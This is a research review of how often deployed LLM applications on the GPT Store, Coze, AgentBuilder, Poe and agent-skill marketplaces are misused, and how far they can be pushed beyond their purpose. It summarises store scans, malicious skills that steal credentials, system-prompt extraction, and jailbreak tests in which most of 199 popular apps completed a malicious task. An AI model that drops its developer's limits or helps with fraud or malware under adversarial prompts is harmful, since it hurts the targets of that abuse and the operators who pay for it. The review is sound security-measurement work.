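# How often deployed LLM applications can be made to do out-of-scope or malicious tasks

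## What counts as an LLM application misbehaving

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. An LLM application is a product, such as a homework tutor or the chat window on an airline's website, that a developer builds for a stated purpose on top of someone else's model. Developers began to make them in large numbers after November 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users build and share their own versions of it, and within a year the app stores for them held hundreds of thousands. Security researchers have since tried to measure how many of these applications do things they should not, or will do them if a user pushes. Their results range from well under 1% to almost 90%. Much of that spread arises because different studies count quite different events as misbehaving.

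### How developers make one

Every application starts from a base model, a general-purpose model that can already translate, write code, summarise a contract and plan a holiday. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that users usually cannot see. On ChatGPT, such an application is called a custom GPT. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that the instructions cover what the application should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. The developer can also attach up to 20 reference files and switch on tools such as web search or image generation. This takes no programming, and *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a one-line description of the product can be enough.

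LLM applications even connect to outside services through ordinary language. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes an early version of this, the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, using the travel site Kayak as an example. Kayak wrote a short description of what its plugin was for, and the platform gave it to the model. When a user asked for a flight, the model used this description, rather than a rule written by a programmer, to decide whether the plugin was relevant, and then worked out which details to send. The platform passed the request to Kayak's server, and the model turned the reply into readable text.

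Suppose a developer builds a travel assistant this way and a user asks it for a script to sort a spreadsheet. A conventional booking site couldn't provide one because nobody wrote that function. The travel assistant can write scripts as soon as it launches because the base model can, so the developer's work is largely to prevent it from doing so. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a change in the developer's role from implementing capabilities to restricting them.

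If the system prompt contains only "You are a friendly travel assistant" and a user asks for a script, the model will probably write it. This isn't obviously misbehavior, since the prompt doesn't forbid it. If the developer adds the capability constraint "Answer only questions about travel", the script is clearly an out-of-scope task, which means it is harmless but outside the product's purpose. Unlike a booking form, which rejects a badly formatted date every time, the model has to interpret the constraint. If a user asks for a script that adds up the hotel bills from a trip, the model may comply or refuse.

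Two common practices make the boundary even vaguer. OpenAI advises creators to prefer concrete positive instructions to long lists of prohibitions. This may well improve the answers, but a developer who follows the advice leaves more of the application's limits unstated. Some applications also have abilities that their developers didn't choose. Zhang and colleagues found 258 applications with a map tool on Baidu's AgentBuilder, including a divorce counsellor. For 117 of them, the map had nothing to do with the stated purpose. The platform had switched it on by default, and the developers had probably forgotten to remove it.

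### The four platforms

A company with programmers and a budget can rent a base model directly and put the result on its own website. But researchers have done most of their counting on platforms, which are services where developers build, host and list applications, because they can collect the public listings automatically. Four platforms recur in this literature. The table lists the base models that Zhang and colleagues recorded for each and the number of applications they collected, up to April 2024 for the GPT Store and September 2024 for the others.

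| Platform | Run by | Base models in 2024 | Applications collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT models only | 576,952 |
| Coze | ByteDance | Doubao on the free plan; Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Moonshot and others on the paid one | 187,115 |
| AgentBuilder | Baidu | Baidu's own Wenxin only | 22,638 |
| Poe | Quora | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Grok and others, plus image and video models | 20,502 |

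The model column matters for interpreting later results because two applications on Poe may run on models from different companies with different safety training. A figure for "Poe" therefore partly reflects which models its developers chose.

The largest of the four is about to close. Personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, creation ended for most corporate (Enterprise) workspaces on 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Workspaces under the US government's FedRAMP security programme, and those with an approved deferral, have until 11 February 2027. In *ChatGPT* (2026), the news site enlinea.pe reported a notice to users with the same December date.

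OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, a name it previously used for a different product. A 2026 plugin is a bundle of instructions, reference files and connected apps that a user loads into ordinary ChatGPT. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) describes the change as a move from a store of small specialised chatbots to one general assistant that adds skills as needed. If that is right, the idea of an out-of-scope task mostly stops applying to ChatGPT, because a travel plugin works inside an assistant that is also supposed to write scripts. The assistant is still not allowed to help with fraud.

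The table describes Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe as they were in 2024, and its lists of models in particular will be out of date. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026), both consumer chatbots announced an end to user-made agents on 15 July 2026, close to when new Chinese rules for human-like AI services came into force. ByteDance's Doubao app is related to Coze but is a separate product.

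Applications also change while their listings stay the same. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it moves the custom GPTs that used it to a similar current one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records one such change on 11 March 2026, when OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ordinary chats and custom GPTs. A test from 2024 therefore covered a combination of prompt and model that may no longer exist, even if the application has kept the same name and prompt.

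### Three things a study may count

Some developers set out to break the rules. An application advertised as a writer of phishing emails, for example, is a misused application. A researcher can identify it from its name, description or configuration, without prompting it. The developer is at fault, the people who receive the emails are harmed, and the platform's review failed to catch the application.

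The travel assistant that writes a spreadsheet script belongs in a separate count of applications that do harmless work outside their purpose. For this count, the tester has to send requests, read the replies, and know the application's purpose, which developers seldom write down in full. Zhang and colleagues assigned each application to one of 20 categories based on its description, then treated tasks from other categories as out of scope. Three volunteers checked a sample of 200 labels and accepted 96% of them, so the labeling seems accurate. But a single label describes only roughly what a developer meant to build. For example, one Coze application plays a physician of ancient times and could fit under education or health, so whether answering a medical question counts as out of scope depends on which label it was given.

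A study may also count applications that can be made to do malicious tasks, meaning those the base model's provider forbids, such as helping with fraud or malware. The same travel assistant could fall into this group if a user found the right wording, even though its developer had no bad intention and nothing in its listing hinted at the problem.

### The capability space

Zhang and colleagues give these ideas a formal shape. They picture everything the base model can do as one large set and call the part that the developer means to keep the application's capability space. Write *M* for the base model, *C* for the developer's constraints, *T* for the set of intended tasks, and *a* for what the user types. The definition is then, in slightly tidied notation:

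$$P_M\big((a,t)\mid C\big) > 0 \ \text{ for } t \in T, \qquad P_M\big((a,t)\mid C\big) \to 0 \ \text{ for } t \notin T$$

Once the constraints are in place, the model has some chance of completing any task in *T* and no chance of completing a task outside it, whatever the user types. For the travel assistant, "find a hotel in Lisbon" is in *T* and "sort this spreadsheet" is outside it.

Strictly speaking, no application meets the second condition. A language model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, which are almost never exactly zero, so a patient user might eventually get the script out of almost any travel assistant. The definition is therefore an ideal, and anyone measuring departures from it must decide how many attempts to allow and how much leakage to tolerate, because the formula specifies neither.

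The same study names three ways the boundary can fail. In a capability downgrade, the application stays within its purpose but does the job badly because someone has fed it misleading input. In the study's example, a cryptocurrency company uses an LLM to audit its own staff. A dishonest employee words a transaction so that the auditor passes it, and the company's customers lose their money. Capability downgrades fall outside the three counts above. Zhang and colleagues measured them in simulated scenarios on six openly available base models, not on deployed applications.

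They call it a capability upgrade when an application does another application's work. In early 2025 the Chinese social network Rednote hurriedly added an LLM translator for Americans who were leaving TikTok, and users found that they could get it to do other jobs. The operator pays for the extra computing time, and legitimate users may get slower service. How much this matters depends on where the application runs. People must sign in to ChatGPT to use a custom GPT, and they could ask ChatGPT itself for the same thing, so an upgrade there gains them little. On a company's own website, an upgrade lets people use a model at the company's expense.

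In a capability jailbreak, the developer's restrictions and the base model's own safety limits both fail, so the application will carry out arbitrary tasks, including malicious ones. The developer still pays for the computing, but the greater harm is to third parties, such as people targeted by fraud.

The published figures use a stricter standard for capability upgrades than the formal definition does, and a much looser one for capability jailbreaks. By definition, an application that can be made to do a single task from another category has a capability upgrade, but the experiments counted only applications that handled tasks from at least 15 categories. A capability jailbreak is defined to mean that for every task outside the set, some input gets the application to do it, but the experiments counted an application if it completed one malicious task.

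### Prevalence as a fraction

A prevalence figure needs a numerator, a denominator and a test that decides which applications go into the numerator. The low figure, 0.27%, is the share of misused applications that the GPTracker project found in a very large collection of GPT Store listings, popular or not. The high figure, 89.45%, is the share of 199 popular applications from the four platforms that completed at least one malicious task when Zhang and colleagues tested them with a series of adversarial prompts. These are requests reworded or framed so that a model does what it would otherwise refuse.

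A legitimate travel assistant with a weak system prompt is not counted in the first numerator but may well be counted in the second. Both percentages can therefore be correct, but their average would not measure anything useful. The denominators also differ, because a share of all listings in a store is not the same as a share of the applications people use. A store contains many applications that hardly anyone opens. A single developer had published 8,530 on the GPT Store, and most mass-produced applications of this kind attract little attention.

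One fraction counts what developers offer and the other counts what a determined tester could extract, so neither measures how often misuse happens. Even developers can't easily observe how often it does, because OpenAI does not let the builders of custom GPTs read their users' conversations. A developer may never find out that a travel assistant is mostly being used to write scripts.

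## Scans of whole app stores

Many misused applications can be identified from their listings alone, so a program can screen hundreds of thousands of listings and leave a few thousand for people to check. These scans have by far the largest samples in the field. They have also produced some of the lowest misuse rates, though a looser definition of misuse can raise the rate considerably.

### How GPTracker searched the GPT Store

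The 0.27% figure comes from *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025). The GPT Store's home page showed only about 200 custom GPTs, so the researchers wrote a program that searched the store for each of 10,000 common English words and saved every listing returned. The program repeated these searches every two weeks, for 16 rounds between 26 March and 23 October 2024. When a custom GPT dropped out of the results, the program visited its address to check whether it still existed. The first round found 511,479 custom GPTs, and the collection had grown to 755,297 by the last.

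This was probably not the whole store. Users had made over three million custom GPTs in the first two months, though some of those may not have been public. English search terms also probably found fewer of the listings in other languages.

To decide which listings broke the rules, Shen and colleagues condensed OpenAI's policies into 11 forbidden scenarios, such as fraud, malware and hate speech. They left out legal, financial and medical advice because OpenAI's rules on these had become unclear. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to give each custom GPT a risk score from 0 to 1 for each scenario, based on its name, description and conversation starters (sample questions that the builder offers to new users). They generated each score three times and took the average.

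Custom GPTs that scored at least 0.70 went on to human review. The researchers chose this cut-off using 459 listings that two of them had labelled by hand. In this test set, 74% of the listings that met the cut-off were misused, and the cut-off caught 83% of the misused ones. But the test set contained only listings that scored 0.5 or more, so the 83% doesn't account for misused GPTs that scored lower.

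Across the store, 3,166 custom GPTs reached the cut-off. Two of the researchers read all of them and kept only those that both judged to be misused. This left 2,051 GPTs made by 1,634 builders.

Requiring both reviewers to agree excludes debatable cases. The researchers examined 120 cases where the reviewers disagreed and found cybersecurity helpers that offered to generate malware, GPTs with names like "Poison Maker" but harmless starters, and chatbots that play real murderers. They therefore describe 2,051 as a conservative lower bound. They also read 120 random listings from below the cut-off and found no misuse, which suggests that the scan missed little, but the sample is small. If 2.5% of the unflagged listings were misused, about nine times the published share, a sample of 120 would still contain no misuse about one time in twenty.

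### What the misused GPTs offered

OpenAI's policies are broad, and many of the 2,051 misused GPTs violate them in relatively mild ways. The fraud scenario includes plagiarism and academic dishonesty, and its most typical GPTs rewrite AI-generated text to evade detection software. One builder published 97 GPTs for this purpose in four hours. The most popular misused GPT, which had 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th in the store's Writing category, also rewrote text to avoid detection. The economic harm scenario includes gambling, and many of its GPTs give sports betting tips. Other misused GPTs are more serious, including some that write malware and one that offered advice on crossing borders illegally.

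An application whose listing breaks the rules may not do what the listing offers. Shen and colleagues tested this on the 1,314 misused GPTs that had conversation starters. A browser extension sent each GPT its own starters, producing 4,579 conversations, and an LLM judge decided whether the replies answered the questions. The table shows the share that did in each scenario, split by whether the GPT used no tools, one of OpenAI's built-in tools (such as web browsing), or an external API (a connection to someone else's online service). A dash marks a group with no published rate. The counts add up to 2,277 because some GPTs fall under two scenarios.

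| Scenario | Misused GPTs | Answered, no tools | Answered, built-in tools | Answered, external API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 77.19% | 82.15% | 100.00% |
| Fraud | 544 | 58.75% | 72.03% | 66.67% |
| Economic harm | 338 | 77.02% | 92.35% | 64.29% |
| Pornography | 174 | 77.54% | 79.49% | 100.00% |
| Physical harm | 156 | 72.87% | 76.47% | – |
| Malware | 148 | 83.62% | 90.00% | – |
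| Hate speech | 123 | 46.24% | 46.88% | – |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 57.81% | 66.67% | – |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 81.58% | 80.65% | – |
| Government decisions | 8 | 93.75% | – | – |

The researchers found no GPTs in the eleventh scenario, child sexual abuse material.

Even applications built to break the rules often failed to do so. The hate speech GPTs left more than half of their own advertised questions unanswered, presumably because the base model's safety training still had some effect. These rates aren't comparable with results from tests in which researchers write the forbidden requests, because the builders' own questions may be quite mild. For example, a sports betting GPT counts as having answered if it names the day's best odds.

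An external API can supply material that the base model wouldn't write itself. One GPT, for instance, connected to a Japanese seller of adult videos and displayed its content in the chat. The study reports that misused GPTs with external APIs had a 22.81% higher answer rate in the illegal activity scenario, though the difference is actually in percentage points (100% versus 77.19%). This result rests on very little data, because only 49 conversations in the whole experiment, from 22 GPTs, used an external API without a built-in tool. In the economic harm scenario, the answer rate was lower with an API than without one, mainly because the outside services failed to connect. There is stronger evidence linking built-in tools to higher answer rates. They appeared in 1,160 conversations, and answer rates were higher with them in eight of the nine scenarios where a comparison is possible.

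### A much higher count from six stores

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, covered a similar number of applications and reported nearly eight times as many bad ones. They collected 786,036 applications from six stores and flagged 15,996 for harmful content. The applications came from the GPT Store (663,119), Coze (51,918), FlowGPT (34,345), Poe (16,544), Cici (13,060) and Character.AI (7,050). Many developers on FlowGPT publish their system prompts, while Cici and Character.AI mostly offer virtual characters to chat with.

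Hou and colleagues searched system prompts for harmful content and flagged 15,996 applications, which is 27.91% of the 57,317 whose prompts they could get. Dividing by all 786,036 applications would give about 2%, but that would wrongly count applications whose prompts they couldn't check. Some developers had made their prompts public. For the GPT Store, the researchers had to get the applications to reveal their prompts one at a time. The abstract describes the flagged applications as having "generated harmful content", but the researchers flagged them based on the text of their prompts, not on anything the applications produced.

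The researchers counted an application only if two detectors both flagged it. The first, the language model Llama3-8B, scored each prompt in 14 categories, including violence, profanity and sexual content, and flagged the application if the scores added up to at least 0.6. The second flagged any prompt containing two or more words from a dictionary of 31,783 "toxic" words in eight languages. The researchers checked a random sample of 374 results by hand and judged 92.51% to be correct.

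This procedure finds a different kind of application from GPTracker's. The dictionary words found most often include "love", "fight", "power" and "intimate". A developer could easily use several of these in a prompt for a jealous knight in a romance story. The language model might then add points for violence and sexual content, and the application would count. GPTracker would count it only if two people judged from its listing that it broke OpenAI's rules, for example by offering pornography.

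The mix of stores also affects the overall rate. FlowGPT supplied 13,562 of the 15,996 flagged applications, or 85%, and more than half of the FlowGPT prompts were flagged. The share was 20.32% on Poe and 25.78% on Character.AI, but the researchers found the Character.AI applications by searching for words from their own toxic dictionary, which biases that figure upward. On Coze they flagged none of the 1,491 prompts they obtained.

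On the GPT Store alone, Hou and colleagues flagged 3.19% of the prompts, still about twelve times GPTracker's 0.27% for the same store. Part of this gap must come from the detection rules and part from reading prompts instead of listings, since a prompt may contain things that a developer keeps out of the description. The sample may also contribute, because the researchers had prompts for only 3.46% of the custom GPTs they collected, and applications that reveal their prompts may not be typical of the store.

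A small manual review found a rate between the two. According to Shen and colleagues, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) read through 1,000 custom GPTs for *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* and identified eight (0.8%) as misused. If these were a random sample, the true share, allowing for sampling error, would be between about 0.35% and 1.6%, which is above GPTracker's figure even at the lower end. Eight cases are too few to tell whether the human readers caught misuse that an automatic filter would miss or applied a looser standard.

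Hou and colleagues also queried applications directly and report a much smaller number, 616, that could carry out malicious tasks. The researchers started with the 31,494 applications that at least one detector had flagged and searched them for 232 keywords related to cybercrime and disinformation. They then sent the matching applications requests with no adversarial wording, trying each request up to three times. They sorted the 616 by task: 198 produced malware, 172 helped with denial-of-service attacks (which overload a website), 171 wrote disinformation, 47 helped to steal data and 28 wrote phishing material.

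The 616 are about 2% of the flagged pool and less than 0.1% of everything collected. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many applications would comply, because the researchers tested only those that already looked suspicious. They call the 616 backdoored, but some of the requests, such as one for a phishing email from an IT department, might have worked on an ordinary chatbot too.

Lin and colleagues studied "Malla", their name for malicious services built on LLMs. They looked at services that criminals openly sell for purposes such as writing malware, and found some hosted on ordinary platforms. Hou and colleagues point out that these paid services are expensive and few in number. So few services would barely change a store-wide percentage, even if each one did far more damage than a betting adviser.

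### Marketplaces for agent skills

In 2026 much of this research moved to agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that a user adds to an AI agent such as a coding assistant. The agent reads the instructions and can run the scripts on the user's computer. Anthropic introduced skills for its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and other companies' agents now support them.

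A malicious skill usually attacks the person who installs it, for example by stealing passwords, whereas a misused GPT helps its user harm someone else, for example by writing phishing emails. The skill's developer therefore has a strong reason to make the listing look innocent. In one case, a skill presented as a calculator gave an attacker control of the user's machine.

To find malicious skills, researchers have to look inside them, and preferably run them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and watched for attempts to send these out or to contact undisclosed servers. Two researchers then reviewed the remaining 762 by hand and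 confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

The real share was probably higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all the unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 skills and bring the share to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test, so it isn't clear what those skills would have done. But a single actor had produced 54.1% of the confirmed skills by copying one template and imitating well-known brands. Without that actor's skills, the confirmed share would have been less than half as large.

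Two later scans give very different percentages:

| Scan | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157, confirmed by running them | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) | 134,934 | 82 with a concealed malicious purpose | 0.06% |
| Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness* | 6,309 | 206, on a language model's verdict | 3.3% |

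The 82 skills in the middle row are only those that hide an attack behind a legitimate-looking function. The scan also flagged skills openly described as malicious, and security-testing tools, which are offensive by design but don't attack the user. The researchers reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills by hand, so 0.06% is best read as a minimum for hidden attacks alone.

Pandey and colleagues scanned their listings between 28 July and 25 August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and gave the skill a threat score. Skills scoring 0.70 or more were labeled malicious, and another 132 listings, scoring between 0.50 and 0.70, were labeled suspicious. Human review of these labels was still in progress when the researchers took their measurements, so they give no estimate of how many are correct. They also sampled only from the middle of the popularity range, excluding the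 most popular skills and those that nobody installs, and they warn against treating their results as marketplace-wide rates. The gap between 3.3% and 0.16% therefore doesn't show that skills became twenty times more dangerous in seven months, especially since a model's verdict on a file is much easier to obtain than a recording of the file stealing a password.

An earlier audit of 31,132 skills, which *SkillProbe* (2026) cites, used an even looser standard and got an even larger number. It found that 26.1% of the skills contained at least one vulnerability, which can be an honest mistake in a well-meant skill.

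Counts can also jump within days. ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular agent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign, ClawHavoc, on 1 February. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account only had to be a week old to publish. By contrast, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills from a historical copy of the same marketplace. Its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, and they counted republished copies separately. Because both figures are counts of malicious listings rather than shares of the marketplace, twelve busy accounts can change them more than thousands of ordinary developers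 can.

### What the platforms removed

Platforms have taken down most of what researchers reported to them. Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024. Two weeks later 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals in the study. Others disappeared gradually, and the researchers reported the remaining 247 in November. Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 potentially problematic custom GPTs and later found that 1,643 (64%) were gone. The registries that hosted the 157 malicious skills removed all of them.

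Liu and colleagues treat these removals as independent confirmation of their labels, because the registries' maintainers reviewed each report and could see user complaints and download logs. This is reasonable, although a maintainer who receives a report of stolen passwords has little reason to keep the skill if the evidence is unclear.

The GPT Store removals also suggest that OpenAI's own review had missed many misused GPTs. Many of those removed had been available for months, with their purpose stated in the listing. Shen and colleagues also found five builders who put a misused GPT back after it was removed. One of these GPTs, "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]", disappeared around the end of July 2024, and its builder republished it on 3 August as "Vortex GPT".

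ClawHub now scans skills after publication. *SkillProbe* describes the scanner as combining antivirus signatures with a language model that reads the code. Later studies of ClawHub therefore see only the skills that passed this scan or haven't yet been through it, which may be quite different from what attackers upload.

### Applications that a listing scan misses

GPTracker's main count depends on builders admitting what they are doing. To find some who don't, Shen and colleagues checked 26,275 web domains from the listings with VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies. Most of these domains don't show what happens in the chat. The researchers counted a domain as malicious if at least four companies did, and found 50 such domains connected to 446 custom GPTs. VirusTotal's reports linked 33 of the 50 to phishing, 28 to malware and 2 to spam, with some overlap.

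One builder made 21 GPTs about subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing, with descriptions that encouraged users to click on the builder's domain, which looked harmless but redirected them to a suspected phishing site. Another made 80 GPTs for everyday jobs like designing logos, and users had interacted with them 139,435 times. Each of those GPTs' pages linked to a suspected malware site. Adding the 446 GPTs to the main count would raise the misused share only from 0.27% to 0.33%, even if none of them were already included.

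However, a flagged domain is a rather weak sign that an application is malicious. Hou and colleagues ran a similar check, counting a domain if at least one security company had marked it as malicious or suspicious. They found 677 such domains out of 7,623, almost all of them from the GPT Store. Those domains belonged to the developers of 4,264 applications, but only 106 of these applications had been flagged for malicious intent.

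System prompts can reveal more than descriptions do. Hou and colleagues compared the two for 44,549 applications and found a poor match in 34.6%. Many of the mismatches were probably due to carelessness, as with an application called "Book Summary" whose only instruction was the word "hello". But another application had computer virus code in its prompt, which a scan of only its developer's description, "the most secure AI source", would have missed.

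Sending messages to every application would catch more of these, but Shen and colleagues estimated that sending even one message to every custom GPT would take four to six years, because OpenAI limited each of their four accounts to 40 messages every three hours. They acknowledge that their method therefore misses applications with an innocent description and no suspicious domain.

Listing scans also miss harmless applications that a user can misdirect, such as the travel assistant. Hou and colleagues deliberately left these applications out because they attributed the weakness mainly to the base model, not the developer's design. There is some evidence that the same weakness is common among agent skills. Pandey and colleagues cite a study by Nöther and colleagues of 473 popular skills, most of which would carry out a malicious action in at least one configuration.

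## Direct tests of 199 popular applications on four platforms

Zhang and colleagues sent out-of-scope and malicious requests to 199 popular applications on the GPT Store, Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe and read the replies. Such tests can show whether a travel assistant will write a script or a phishing email when a user asks, which a scan of listings can't. Of the 199, 144 would handle tasks from at least 15 of 20 categories. The researchers got 178 to complete at least one malicious task with adversarial prompts, but only 17 when they asked plainly.

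### Choosing the applications

The researchers took the 50 most used applications on each platform. One on AgentBuilder was no longer available at the time of testing, which left 199. These were only about one in every 4,000 of the 807,207 applications the researchers had collected, but they accounted for between 46.59% and 72.76% of users, depending on the platform. The results therefore describe popular applications, and may not hold for the hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone uses.

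Taking 50 applications from each platform also gives the small platforms as much weight as the large one. The GPT Store held 71% of the collected applications and AgentBuilder less than 3%, yet each supplied about a quarter of the sample. An overall figure such as 89.45% is therefore close to an unweighted average of the four platforms' rates.

The researchers based their 20 categories, which include Books, Law, Shopping and Weather, on how Google, Apple and Amazon sort the apps in their stores. They assigned each application to a category using BART-large-mnli, a language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. After translating any non-English descriptions into English, they gave the model each application's description as the first statement and each category as a possible conclusion, then chose the category that fitted best.

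A general writing assistant may be meant to draft contracts, lesson plans and product descriptions, so much of its ordinary work would look out of scope under a single label. An application could also count as straying even if its system prompt contained no capability constraint, which was true of 43% of the AgentBuilder prompts that the researchers surveyed separately. The 144 applications can therefore do a wide range of work, but only some of them were exceeding limits set by their developers.

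### The harmless requests

The researchers collected harmless requests from three sources and sent each application those from categories other than its own. They did not rely on asking each application what it could do, because the answer may include abilities it lacks or leave out some it has.

Many applications show new users a few sample questions. Zhang and colleagues collected these from applications in every category, checked them by hand and kept five per category, which they call default cases. For example, a law application might offer a question about ending a lease, and a travel assistant that answers it has performed an out-of-scope task.

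The sample questions that developers choose cover only part of what users might ask, so the researchers added generated tasks. They picked five applications at random from each category and wrote a profile of each, covering its name, description, category and the abilities it listed when asked. They gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which generated five tasks outside those abilities. For a weather application, it might generate a coding task. The researchers then selected five of the 25 tasks in each category.

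They also wrote ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons a year has, to see whether an application would answer ordinary questions. With the 100 default cases and 100 generated ones, this makes 210 harmless requests.

It isn't clear how the researchers categorized the generated cases. A coding task that GPT-4o wrote for a weather application could be counted as Weather or as Developer & Code. If it was counted as Weather, an application that was good at coding would also seem to have handled a weather task, and the category counts would be somewhat too high.

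The categories also overlap. Questions from Books and from Education & Learning may need much the same ability, so an application that answers both isn't necessarily working far outside its scope. The researchers therefore counted an application as having a capability upgrade only if it performed tasks from at least 15 categories. They don't specify how many of a category's questions it had to complete, or whether its own category counted towards the 15. Zhang and colleagues' slides for the NDSS conference in February 2026 describe the 144 applications as performing more than 15 types of task beyond their intended scope, but the body of the paper sets the threshold at 15 or more.

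### The malicious requests

Security researchers have published many ways to make a base model ignore its safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an application's narrower purpose protects against them. They collected malicious questions, which they describe only as being of various types, and reproduced four published techniques to turn them into adversarial prompts. The techniques range from persuasion to automatically generated prompts. The charts show six results for each application, one for the plain request and five for prompts with varying degrees of adversarial wording.

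Because a model's replies vary between attempts, the researchers tried each refused prompt three times and counted a successful defence only if the application refused every time. There were five adversarial prompts, so an application was counted among the 178 unless it refused all of about 15 attempts.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o, recorded whether each reply addressed the question, whether it was a refusal, and how accurate it was on a scale from 0 to 10. Three volunteers checked a random sample of 300 decisions and found 283 of them correct (94.33%). Most of the mistakes involved tasks that called for an image. The judge could read only text, so it sometimes accepted a written description instead.

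The researchers didn't instruct the judge to assess whether a reply was harmful, so an application that answered a malicious question vaguely, without refusing, might have counted as completing the task even if its answer was useless. The accuracy score could have screened out such replies, but the researchers don't mention a minimum. It is also unclear how serious the malicious questions were. Some of the 178 applications may have written working malware, while others may have done nothing worse than the mildest misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues found.

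### Results by platform

The table shows how many applications on each platform completed each kind of task.

| Applications | GPT Store | Coze | AgentBuilder | Poe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 199 |
| Answered general-knowledge questions | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 172 (86%) |
| Did tasks from 15 or more categories | 49 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 144 (72.36%) |
| Did a malicious task when asked plainly | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 (8.54%) |
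| Did a malicious task under adversarial prompts | 46 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 178 (89.45%) |

Two of these numbers are in doubt. The table follows the paper's results table, which lists 33 applications with a capability upgrade on AgentBuilder and 27 on Poe, but Zhang and colleagues give the reverse in their text. They probably swapped the two by accident, since the total is 144 either way, and the other rows don't show which version is right. The rates for AgentBuilder and Poe are 67% and 54% if the table is right, or 55% and 66% if the text is right. These figures therefore don't support a claim that one of the two platforms controls its applications better.

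The general-knowledge row is weak evidence of misuse, since few developers would mind if a travel assistant answered a question about the number of seasons in a year. But it helps show how much the 15-category threshold matters. Applications that failed the general-knowledge questions rarely did anything outside their own category, so the formal definition's threshold of one other category would probably have given a figure closer to 172 than to 144.

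Zhang and colleagues describe a capability upgrade as a stage on the way to a full jailbreak, but they counted more jailbreaks than upgrades because their test for an upgrade was much stricter. The platform totals imply that at least 37 applications completed a malicious task without reaching 15 categories.

### Tools and base models

Custom GPTs went furthest beyond their intended purpose. All 50 completed tasks in more than ten categories, and 49 did so in 15. The researchers attribute this partly to OpenAI's default settings, which give a new custom GPT web search and the image generator DALL·E. With these defaults, a recipe assistant can also draw a logo and look up the weather.

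Coze and AgentBuilder applications had fewer built-in capabilities. Their base models couldn't produce images, and an application could look up current information only if it had a suitable plugin. As a result, no application outside the Image & Video category on either platform could do image tasks, and only three on Coze and 14 on AgentBuilder could do weather tasks. Poe applications did slightly better on image tasks because Poe offers dedicated image and video models, such as DALL-E-3 and Pika.

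But missing tools can't explain the whole gap. An application could fail five of the 20 categories and still count, so a Coze application that lacked only image and weather tools would have passed easily. Without web search, it may also have failed some questions about news, shopping or cryptocurrency prices. The base models probably also differ in how readily they leave their assigned role. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that one capability constraint held much better on Baidu's Wenxin than on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model available on Poe.

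The mix of applications may also matter. The four platforms had similar mixes across their full listings, with Education & Learning the largest category on each, at 16% to 21% of applications. But the 50 most used applications on a platform may differ from its full listings, and those on Poe included at least one image generator that could not answer a question in words.

The GPT Store's operator has the least reason to worry about its rate, 98%, since users could ask ChatGPT itself for the same things. An upgrade matters more on a company's own website, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such websites or companies' internal tools. They argue that any application built in the same way faces similar risks, and their results on four quite different platforms partly support this. But a company with its own programmers can put checks around the model that a hobbyist on Coze may not know about.

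### Why some applications stayed on task

Every custom GPT answered the general-knowledge questions, but 16 applications on Poe, seven on AgentBuilder and four on Coze did not. The researchers found three design features that kept these 27 applications on task.

Some applications follow a fixed workflow. One on Coze is an IQ test with ten questions that users must go through in order. It won't write a spreadsheet script on request, because no step in the test involves writing one. Other applications accept or produce only a particular format. One on Poe makes an image out of anything the user types, so even a question about the seasons produces a picture. Users can change the picture by changing their wording, but they can't get the application to translate text. Zhang and colleagues compare both designs to traditional software, which has strict rules for input and output.

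Some applications check the topic of each message instead. One on Coze answers only if the message relates to self-driving tours, and this check blocked the general-knowledge questions. But several other applications with a topic check still did out-of-scope tasks. The base model itself does the checking, so a borderline request, like the one for a script that adds up hotel bills, may get through. A user can connect almost any task to almost any topic, and the developer can't list all the connections in advance.

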